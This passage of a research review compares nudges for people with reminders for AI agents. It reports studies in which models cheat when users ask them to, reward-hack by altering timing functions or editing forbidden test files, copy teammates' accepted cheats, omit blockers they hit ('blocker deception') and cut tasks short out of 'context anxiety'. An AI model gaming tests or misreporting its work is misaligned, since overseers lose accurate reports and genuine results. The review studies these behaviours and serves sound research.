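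GPT-4, a 2023 model and the oldest of the four, usually reported honestly with any of the six. The other three models still cheated in most cases with five of them, and only the prohibition at the end of the user's message changed their usual response. Across all four models, that prohibition had an odds ratio of 0.008, which would reduce average compliance with requests to cheat from 93% to roughly 10%.

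Reminders worked better in the tax task, at least when they came at the end of the user's message. There, all three kinds led to mostly honest declarations from every model except Llama. The specific reminder had no detectable effect when placed in the system prompt.

This advantage of the user's message is surprising, because models are supposed to give system prompts priority. But the added sentence also came after the request to cheat and looked like part of the same person's message, so a model could reasonably take it as the user's final instruction. The experiment can't separate the effect of coming last from the effect of coming from the user, and neither can Bui's observation that OpenDev's reminders worked better in the user role.

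Köbis and colleagues didn't give the reminders to the people who acted as agents, so their results don't show whether models or people respond more to reminders. They ran the four models in December 2024 and January 2025, and all four are now well behind the best models.

### Rules against cheating on tests

Coding agents can also cheat when automatic tests judge their work, by earning a good score without doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. One of its methods was to alter the function that measured time, so that the scoring program used false times.

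In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer repeated one of these tasks with o3. Another language model judged that o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but a "more situational instruction" reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The engineer also found signs that o3 recognized the task as an evaluation, so the instruction may have changed how it interpreted the situation rather than made it more attentive to rules.

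*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating more directly by giving agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, a correct program returns 2 for a certain input, but the researchers changed the test to expect 3. An agent can pass only by violating the task description, for example by writing code that returns 3 for that input alone.

The experiment compared four sets of instructions, all of which included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". The loosest asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. The next left out the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of these two sets. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to tailor its code to the tests. On ordinary versions of the problems, the choice of instructions did not significantly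 affect the agents' success.

The strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems, but it had much less effect in larger software projects:

| Tasks | Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loose to strict wording | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems | Loose to strict wording | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Large projects | Loose to strict wording | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
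| Large projects | Loose to strict wording | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Large projects | Strict wording plus a way to quit | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Large projects | Strict wording plus a way to quit | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The last two rows suggest why strict wording may fail. The instructions told agents to stop when they found a faulty test, but the harness kept reporting failed tests and prompting another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, the two OpenAI models usually stopped cheating. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. It is also more than a nudge, because it gives the agent a new action.

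Some models cheated despite a specific prohibition in capital letters. In the large projects, more than 79% of the successful cheats by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing the test files, which every version of the instructions forbade. Making the files read-only stopped that method, and hiding them reduced cheating to nearly zero, though agents without access to the tests also did worse on ordinary tasks. All the models in this study date from 2025.

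### A teammate's accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams of newer models on the short *ImpossibleBench* problems. Vaid told every agent not to edit the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete the task. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

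Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's submitted code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Differences between the problems could explain some of that gap, because an accepted cheat is more likely to appear on a problem where cheating is easy.

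Experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty. With one accepted cheat placed in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 96% of cases instead of 44%, GPT-4.1 in 86% instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view.

The 44% starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is itself an effect of wording. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, though it didn't permit cheating. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, although they had seen nobody else cheat. Team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

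A teammate's cheat might work as permission or simply as a demonstration, since it shows agents a program that passes when every honest one fails. Vaid favors permission, and the labels did matter, as copying fell from 96% to 68% when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. Demonstration alone doesn't explain everything either, because showing lone agents a working cheat raised their cheating only from 4 to 12 cases in 60.

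Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first problem reached 30% within three rounds after the cheat appeared. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbor cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents without one.

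Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. In a separate experiment, one warning cut the number from 61 to 12 of 80, and two cut it to 2. But once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

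The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true, and the automatic grader accepted the proof. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

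These shifts are far larger than the 0.9 percentage point average for social cues in the US government trials. But those cues mostly came in letters and emails, whereas Vaid's agents saw working code for a task they couldn't pass honestly. Vaid tested no people, so the experiments can't show whether agents are more easily influenced than human programmers.

### Which features of a message matter

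Naming the particular offense may not be enough to make a reminder work. In the die-roll task, the three newer models usually cheated after the specific reminder, just as they did after the general one. The message that changed their behavior was a specific order. Köbis and colleagues didn't test a general order, such as a ban on all dishonesty, so we can't tell how much the specific wording contributed.

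*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) compared commands with neutral statements. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the system prompt said that a state regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten models always chose a certified supplier, and the other two did so 96% and 83% of the time. When the prompt said only that the state had passed an environmental regulation covering such purchases, compliance averaged 70% and ranged from 19% to 100%.

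The neutral version, as Okamoto and colleagues quote it, leaves out what the regulation requires, though they describe the two versions as differing in wording but not content. A model that bought the cheaper toner may have failed to work out the rule, so the drop mixes the effects of a softer tone and missing information.

Adding information to a clear command can make a model less likely to follow it. When a note said that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while five other models still complied every time. The fine equals the money saved by choosing the cheapest supplier, so a company that expected to escape most audits would profit from breaking the rule.

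The placement of a reminder also matters, though no single position is best. When a note from an honest teammate appeared just above that teammate's code in Vaid's shared record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. The chat warnings were more effective, but they also differed in wording and appeared with different records. Okamoto's commands worked well in the system prompt, where most of Köbis's reminders had failed. But the user in the purchasing task hadn't asked the agent to break the rule, so the command didn't have to override a direct request.

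Developers still rely on such instructions with current models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Because these instructions came from the developer, the improvement is better evidence that the models obey orders than that they respond to nudges.

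## How long does the effect of a nudge last?

A nudge's effect on people lasts longest when a default stays in place, or when repeated messages lead to new habits or purchases. Its effect on a language model agent ends with the session, unless someone saves the nudge's text and loads it again or trains the model on it. Within a session, one kind of reminder kept its full effect for about 100 messages, while the effect of others had mostly faded by then.

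### Letters about electricity

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied letters from the company Opower that compared a household's electricity use with that of 100 similar neighbors and gave tips for saving. The trials covered 234,000 households at three US sites, including households that received no letters. After about two years, Opower stopped writing to a random third of the recipients and continued writing to the rest. This made it possible to separate the remaining effect of the old letters from the effect added by new ones.

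In the week after each of the first four letters, recipients cut their electricity use by about 0.19 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what three 60-watt bulbs use in an hour. Their use then began to rise again. Among households that got a letter every three months, each cut would have disappeared in just over three months without another letter. The cuts after later letters were less than a fifth as large, but the total saving kept growing and reached about 3% of electricity use in the second year.

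Households whose letters stopped still used about 2% less electricity than the control group, on average, over the next two to three years. Their savings shrank by 10% to 20% a year, four to eight times more slowly than they had between the early letters. Households that kept getting letters saved 50% to 60% more than those whose letters stopped. The program saved $100 to $149 of electricity per household over four to five years, compared with the $41 to $63 it would have saved if savings had ended with the last letter, as regulators had typically assumed.

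Some of this persistence takes no effort, because an efficient refrigerator saves electricity whether or not anyone thinks about it. Utilities' programs for such improvements explained only a small share of the savings. The rest came from habits and smaller purchases, such as light bulbs, but the data don't show how much came from each.

### Four weeks at the gym

Two years of letters is an unusually long treatment. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, tested four-week programs on 61,293 members of a US gym chain. The programs combined text messages, emails and small rewards, so some were more than nudges. While they ran, 45% of the programs significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Only 8% had a significant effect afterward.

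Eight percent is about four of the 53 programs, and testing 53 programs with no effect at the usual threshold would produce two or three significant results by chance. But the other programs' effects may have lasted undetected. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) points out that each program had only about 1,000 participants, enough to reliably detect a change of about 0.32 visits a week. The significant effects during the programs were 0.14 to 0.40 visits, on top of an average of 1.48, so an effect that lasted at half strength would usually have been missed. When Milkman's team looked only at the programs that had worked, they found some carry-over, in about the same proportion as earlier research had.

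### Defaults that stay in place

A default stays in force without repeated messages. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested defaults with UK employers that let staff save part of each paycheck. Nine months after one experiment began, participation was 48 percentage points higher among employees enrolled automatically than among those who had to sign up. In a second experiment, with 3,605 people, the gap was also 48 points in the eighteenth month of employment.

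A default can keep people in a plan without adding much to their savings. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine US companies that had introduced automatic pension enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. According to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrollment raised saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases by 0.3%. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* gives 2.2% as the earlier estimate for automatic enrollment.

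Part of the shortfall came from people rejecting the default. Only 40% of employees with automatic increases accepted the first one, and more opted out later. The rest of the shortfall came from decisions the default didn't cover. Employees often changed jobs, sometimes before they had the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left.

The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* shows how much these losses matter. At companies that adopted automatic enrollment and automatic increases together, the estimated gain in saving was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions, but only 0.8% based on what employees actually did. So the 48-point gap in the UK experiments is good evidence that a default's effect can last at least 18 months, but weak evidence that the default makes people richer.

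### Instructions that fade during a conversation

For an agent, a message far back in its context is like an old letter to a person. The shopping experiments can't show how long such a message keeps affecting the agent's decisions, because each run ended with the purchase. The evidence comes from studies of instructions and reminders in longer conversations.

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test whether a chatbot still followed its prompt at a given round, they replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question. A short program then checked the answer, for example by detecting its language. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped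 following its instruction, and GPT-3.5 also drifted from its own.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it produces the next one. In a smaller LLaMA model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They note that this shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together. The chatbots also gradually adopted each other's instructions, which suggests another cause. A chatbot that starts to write joyfully because its partner does is responding to its partner's competing example as well as following its own prompt less.

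They also tried repeating the system prompt before every message from the other chatbot. Their own method, which increases the attention on the original prompt without adding text, achieved a better balance between following the instruction and general performance. A developer can use this method only with access to the model's internal calculations. Both models are very old, so the speed of their drift is weak evidence of how quickly current agents drift.

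### Does drift level off?

If instructions kept losing influence, long tasks would inevitably go wrong. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's predictions for the next word differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard for staying on goal. The measure, called KL divergence, is zero if the two models agree exactly. They describe its change from one turn to the next with this formula:

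D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here D(t) is the divergence at turn t, and g is the model's systematic tendency to drift away or come back. This tendency depends on how far the model has already drifted. The term η is random variation, and δ is how much a reminder reduces the divergence.

For an invented example, let g(D) = 3 − 0.5 × D, ignore the random variation and start at a divergence of 2. The next value is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and the one after that is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. The increases get smaller as the divergence approaches 6, where g is zero. Now add a reminder that takes off 2 points, either once after turn 4 or after every turn from then on:

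| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.88 | 5.94 | 5.97 |
| One reminder | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 3.75 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 5.72 |
| Repeated reminders | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 3.75 | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.22 |

The effect of a single reminder halves every turn, so the divergence returns toward 6. With repeated reminders, the divergence settles at 2. In this model, a single reminder lowers the long-run level only if it also changes g, for instance because its text remains in the context.

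Dongre and colleagues tested three models that played customers in conversations with an airline's or a shop's agent. Without reminders, divergence did not appear to grow without limit. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 without reminders to 3.3–3.4 with them.

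They conclude that the reminders lowered the stable level. But they also report that drift sometimes resumed after a reminder, and two temporary dips would also lower an average over all turns.

The paper also estimated the stable level directly, in a task where a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for conflicting changes. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B. The rise contradicts the paper's description of a consistent downward shift.

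The estimates are uncertain because each comes from a conversation of only eight turns. They depend on a slope, which is −0.5 in the invented example. Four of the six fitted slopes are close to −1, between −0.96 and −1.25. Random variation in divergence around a fixed average, with no link between one turn and the next, would give a slope of about −1, and a reminder's effect would then be gone one turn later. The slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders is −2.44, which implies that every deviation returns on the opposite side 1.44 times as large, so the swings keep growing. The measurements support the claim that drift didn't keep growing over a few turns, but they don't establish the formula.

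### Long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used much longer conversations. Its data were 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, donated by 29 people, and the longest had 2,484 user turns. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation so far and asked a model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. A judging model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant, which would be to say that it has no favorites. The researchers compared this score with the score after meaningless filler text of the same length.

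In one session tested on 23 models, the real conversation lowered the score by at least 0.3 points for 17 of them. The drop appeared early in the session. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.04 points after 5 steps, 0.68 after 25 and 0.60 after 1,500. Across all 57 sessions, the drop was slightly smaller late in a session than early on. Replacing the history with a summary made no meaningful difference on average across 169 replacements. These results agree with the claim that drift levels off, though it does so too early for "decay" to be a good description.

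Newer models differ widely, with a drop of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores dropped by an average of 0.17 points across all sessions, but when the researchers averaged them with a GPT model's scores, the drop was indistinguishable from zero. The scores also measure how a model talks, and a model that names a favorite language may still do the user's work correctly.

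Ding and colleagues then inserted a short exchange to tell the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and show it how to answer with a single command. This reminder raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated topics, such as converting kilometers to meters, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so most of the gain came from the reminder's content. The reminder's advantage over the better of two such unrelated exchanges was 0.83 points immediately afterward and 0.99 points roughly 50 to 120 messages later. The effect of restating the session's original goal faded over the same number of messages.

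A second experiment tested whether the exchange also helped the model produce exact output formats that it didn't mention, such as a table with a fixed header. The table shows how often the output was correct:

| Inserted exchange | Immediately afterward | About 100 messages later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Assistant reminder with an example | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| Unit conversions | 97.1% | 81.7% |

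Here the reminder's benefit fell from 12.9 percentage points to 3.3, and the unit conversions worked just as well at first.

The two experiments probably differ because the reminder nearly answers the questions in the first one. A model that can still read that it has no aesthetic preferences has a direct answer when someone asks what kind of code it finds most beautiful, however many messages have passed. Neither exchange contains anything about the header of a table, so either one can help there only by prompting the model to be more careful in general, and that effect seems brief. This fits the earlier finding that reminders work best when they supply a specific fact. It also suggests that developers may need to insert a reminder of a fact only once but must repeat a general prompt to be careful, at some risk of the fatigue that repeated alerts cause in people.

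### From one session to the next

A model's only record of a session is its context, and a new session normally starts with a new context. If the harness leaves a reminder out of the next session's input, the reminder has no effect in that session, however often the agent followed it before.

A harness can make a nudge persist by saving its text to a file and loading the file at the start of every session. To the developer this looks like a lasting default, but the model receives it as a new message each time. If the model and the rest of the context stay the same, the nudge's effect should therefore be about as strong in the hundredth session as in the first. People can get used to repeated letters because they remember the earlier ones, but an agent without saved history can't remember earlier sessions.

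A nudge's effect can also last through the work it influenced. If a label leads a coding agent to choose one software library over another, the agent in the next session won't see the label, but it will find the library in the project and probably keep using it. Similarly, a household can keep saving electricity because a letter once led it to buy an efficient refrigerator. The experiments described here each stayed within a single session, so they don't show how often this happens or how much of a nudge's effect lasts this way.

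### Training a model on its reminders

A developer can also train the model itself to behave as if it had received a reminder. Luo and colleagues, whose reminders for small coding models appeared earlier, did this in three stages. They trained the model on 8,000 records of successful coding work in the first stage and on 2,000 examples of following reminders in the second.

In the third stage, the model attempted coding tasks without reminders, and automatic tests checked the results. If an attempt succeeded, the researchers trained the model to repeat what it had done. If it failed, their software then wrote reminders. One summarized which tests had failed and applied to the whole attempt, while others concerned a single step, such as a search error that the model had ignored. A second copy of the model, the "teacher", read the failed attempt with the reminders added and calculated at each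 point how likely it would be to write each possible next word. The researchers trained the first copy, which couldn't see the reminders, to match the teacher's probabilities.

They call the method On-Policy Reminder Distillation, or OPRD. After training, they removed the teacher and all the reminders. The table shows the share of tasks that the models then solved on their own, averaged over three benchmarks:

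| Training so far | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Successful coding examples | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Examples of following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| Third stage | 47.9% | 55.9% |

The smaller model gained 11.3 points, but not all of that came from reminders. The coding examples added 2.7 points, the examples of following reminders added 2.3 and the third stage added 6.3. The third stage also includes practice on the model's own successes. When Luo and colleagues replaced that part with distillation on every attempt, successful or not, the model reached 46.0%, 4.4 points above the second stage. This suggests that distillation provides most of the third stage's benefit. However, they didn't run the third stage without reminders, so the reminders' exact share is unknown.

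The error counts need a similar adjustment. On 200 test tasks, the smaller model made 446 errors before training and 222 after it. The coding examples alone had already reduced errors to 378, so the two later stages together account for 156 of the 224 avoided errors. The reminders targeted the four kinds of error that the researchers counted, so that count was likely to fall. The rise in solved tasks is stronger evidence that the training helped.

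The lasting version worked at least as well as reminders given during the task. Showing reminders to the smaller model after its second stage of training raised its score by 4.9 points, while the third stage raised it by 6.3. The difference is small, and the comparison is uneven because the third stage included a lot of extra practice. But the reminders also had an advantage, because those that applied to a whole attempt drew on the test results of an earlier failure, which a working agent often wouldn't have.

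Training also changed how the model responded to new reminders. After the first stage of training, the smaller model corrected or avoided the error 49.3% of the time when reminded. After the second stage, this rose to 77.1%. How an agent responds to reminders therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

After this training, some of the behavior outlasted the messages, as it did in households that may have formed habits from two years of letters. But receiving the letters was enough to change households, whereas a model that reads the same reminder in a thousand sessions stays the same until someone trains it. The durations can't be compared either, because Allcott and Rogers tracked households for more than two years after the last letter, while Luo and colleagues tested models that had just finished training. A trained model doesn't forget as time passes, but later training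 on other tasks could weaken what it learned, and Luo and colleagues didn't test for that.

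## When do nudges and reminders backfire?

Nudges can do harm by distracting people, suggesting the wrong target, or arriving so often that people ignore them or leave. Agents have had similar problems with distraction and wrong targets. The evidence that agents start to ignore repeated messages is weak, and none of it shows that they resent being steered, as people sometimes do. Several of the best-known agent cases are anecdotes in which engineers or users described a problem without counting how often it happened.

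### Distraction

For one week each month, Texas used electronic highway signs to show drivers how many people had died on the state's roads that year. Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen reported in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022) that crashes rose by 1.52% within 5 kilometers of a sign during those weeks, and by 1.35% within 10 kilometers. After adjusting for the fact that not every sign necessarily showed the death toll during those weeks, they estimated that displaying it raised crashes over the next 10 kilometers by 4.5%, about as much as raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour.

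Madsen and Hall (2022), in *The Dark Side of Nudges*, argue that the statistics distract drivers just when they should focus on the road. This explanation fits their finding that crashes rose more when the sign showed a larger death toll. It also fits a University of Minnesota summary's report that the effect disappeared after the campaign week. However, crash records can't show what a driver was looking at, and the 4.5% figure assumes that campaign weeks differed from other weeks only in what the signs displayed.

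An agent's task usually pauses while the model processes a message, so a reminder can't distract the agent the way it could distract a driver approaching a curve. Extra text can still lower the agent's accuracy, as irrelevant text and repeated rules did for Serval's small model.

A reminder can also direct an agent's attention to the wrong part of a task. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested messages telling coding agents to check their work, sent either at regular intervals or after each edit. The reminders raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points on two sets of programming tasks. On VisualBench, where the appearance and interactive behavior of the result matter, work done with reminders did worse than work done without them, by a net 3.2 points in preference comparisons. The paper recommends adding checks of the displayed result, which suggests that the agents had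 concentrated on the code. The difference is small, so it is only weak evidence of harm.

### Needless checks and refusals

The same experiments provide little sign that reminders to verify waste an agent's time. With after-edit reminders in the system role, Qwen3.7-Max gained 7.1 points on command-line tasks and produced 33% less output. With the same kind of reminder in the user role, it gained 14.3 points and produced 28% less output. It may have avoided longer repairs by checking its work early.

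It is harder to tell how much the agents checked their work. They ran a command within two turns of 90% to 97% of the after-edit reminders in the user role, but agents on a command line run commands most of the time anyway. Running a program also doesn't establish that it meets the user's requirements.

Needless refusals are another possible side effect of reminders. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) gave harmful requests to models that process images as well as text. The models failed to refuse more often as they made more tool calls. Inserting the original request and image again just before the final answer reduced these failures by 7.6% on average. A developer would want these refusals, but the result doesn't show whether the same reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests, because the failure rate covers only harmful ones.

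### Repeating the mistake

When an agent's tool call fails, a harness might quote the call and tell the agent not to try it again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that this instruction did not reduce repetition in agents built on small models, though it did reduce the tokens they generated per attempt from 67 to 47.

Reminders can backfire, probably because language models tend to copy text in their context. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) reports that a record of a failed call makes agents running on small models more likely to repeat the call, mainly because the record contains its exact wording. These models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The best models of 2026 are far larger, so they may be less prone to this.

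Deleting the failed call from the context doesn't reliably prevent the model from repeating it. The model then receives the same context that led to the failure, and if it always chooses the most probable next word, it will make the same call again. *Feedback That Backfires* concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but that the failed call itself shouldn't be the change. Blocking the call in the software that selects the model's words reduced repetition most cleanly, but this isn't a nudge because it removes an option.

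OpenDev's message that a file has changed and needs rereading follows this advice, since it gives the model a new fact and a different next step. A harness that pastes the failed command into its warning may give a small model something to copy.

### Numbers that suggest the wrong target

In 2007, the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues reported that telling households the average electricity use in their neighborhood led low users to use more. The figure was meant to shame heavy users, but thrifty households also learned from it that they had room to spare. Opower's letters, which made a similar comparison, reduced electricity use on average, though use could still have risen in some homes.

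For agents, the closest counterpart is a count of how much context remains. Engineers at Cognition came across the problem while rebuilding the company's coding agent, Devin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it apparently predicted it would run out of context, even with plenty left. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and gave very precise wrong numbers. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence that the model felt anything.

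Cognition restored normal behavior by enabling a mode that allowed a million tokens while capping actual use at 200,000. The model then acted as if it had plenty of space. This was an engineering observation, and Nolan doesn't report the rate of unfinished tasks before or after the change.

Anthropic saw the same behavior in its own harness. Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up early when the harness summarized its history, so the harness periodically started a new agent with an empty context and a file describing the work so far. The behavior had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls these context resets "dead weight" for that model.

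Some models may give up too soon because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. In a controlled comparison, *Lost in Context* (2026) found that models showing context anxiety overestimated the tokens a problem would take by about 24%, while models that attempted problems without it underestimated by 19%. If a task needs 100,000 tokens and 110,000 remain, a model that estimates 124,000 will stop, while one that estimates 81,000 will start and succeed. The comparison shows that overestimating and giving up occur together, but not that a better estimate would have kept the model working.

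Instructions can change a related behavior considerably. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), models could decide for themselves when to compact their context, meaning to replace it with a shorter version. Some runs included an instruction to consider this only when the context was 85% full. The table shows how full it typically was when each model first compacted:

| Model | Context budget, tokens | With the instruction | Without it |
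|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 128,000 | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus | 128,000 | almost never compacted | 16% |

Early compaction isn't always a mistake. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens in total when it managed its own context, which saves money. The paper notes that developers train many models to keep their context short, so a model that compacts at 16% may do so because of its training rather than because it misjudges its remaining space.

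In 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* still warns developers that in very long sessions the model occasionally trims its work or suggests starting a new session, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown or, if that isn't possible, adding a message that begins "You have ample context remaining."

That message could also backfire if it isn't true, because an agent that expects more space may run out before saving its progress. In an earlier sample prompt, Anthropic avoids this risk by telling the model that the harness will shorten the context automatically, and asking it to save its progress as the limit approaches and then keep working.

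### Fatigue and annoyance

Hospital software often shows clinicians so many warnings that they start dismissing them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used health records to test two explanations. Clinicians might be overloaded by too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they might become desensitized to an alert they have seen many times. The researchers found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as alerts repeated.

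Clinicians may still have been paying attention. An alert often repeats because someone has already rejected it, perhaps for a good reason that still applies. The study also observed ordinary practice rather than assigning alerts at random, so clinicians who saw many repeats may have had different patients or work from the others.

The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study relied on nurses' own reports at one point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's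 chart to do something else. The timing of alerts may therefore matter as well as their number.

Reminders can also drive people away. In a field experiment with a charity, Mette Damgaard and Christina Gravert found that an extra email raised one-time donations by 66% and unsubscriptions from the mailing list by 76%, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*. Some of the people who unsubscribed would probably have given again later. Counting those lost gifts, which a measure of immediate donations would miss, the researchers estimated that the reminder reduced the appeal's total gains by a third.

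Damgaard and Gravert (2018), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, attribute the unsubscriptions to annoyance and perhaps guilt at not giving. They also report evidence from a second experiment that people anticipate these feelings. The journalist Alex Daniels writes that fewer donors unsubscribed when the charity promised to send fewer requests. That fits the idea that people were avoiding future emails as well as reacting to the one they had just received.

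The evidence for fatigue in agents is much weaker. Bui capped OpenDev's reminders but doesn't report how compliance changed with each repetition. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, reminders at regular intervals produced gains of 3.8 points on command-line tasks and 3.1 on software projects, about the same as the 3.5 and 3.6 points from reminders after edits. Meta also got nearly the same results from constant and selective reminders. If agents quickly became desensitized, we would expect frequent reminders to do worse. These averages could still hide a gradual decline, which a researcher could check for by comparing responses to the first and twentieth copies of the same message.

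An agent can't unsubscribe from reminders the way a person can leave a mailing list. If it declines a preselected product, it may have found a better one, so the choice isn't evidence of resentment. Failing to follow a reminder isn't either. But people who work with an agent can resent its reminders, as happened with Claude.

### Reminders in long conversations

In October 2025, Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 included the statement that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." Anthropic could therefore add reminders at the end of the user's message, and it instructed Claude to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise continue normally.

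Some users could read the reminders in Claude's displayed reasoning. The essay *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes their instructions to skip flattery, point out flaws in dubious theories and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. It complains that Claude became cold and critical partway through a conversation, and quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of the reminders.

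These are anecdotes from a hostile essay, with no count of affected conversations and no comparison with conversations that had no reminder. Reading the instructions could also have changed how users interpreted Claude's replies, even where the replies had changed little. The reminder asked for less praise, among other things. A user with a sound idea might reasonably call the new tone a side effect, though it could be the whole benefit for someone with a delusion.

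The reminder's passage about mania and psychosis repeats, almost word for word, instructions in the system prompt for Sonnet 4.5. If repeating them changed Claude's tone, the cause was probably their greater prominence rather than new information.

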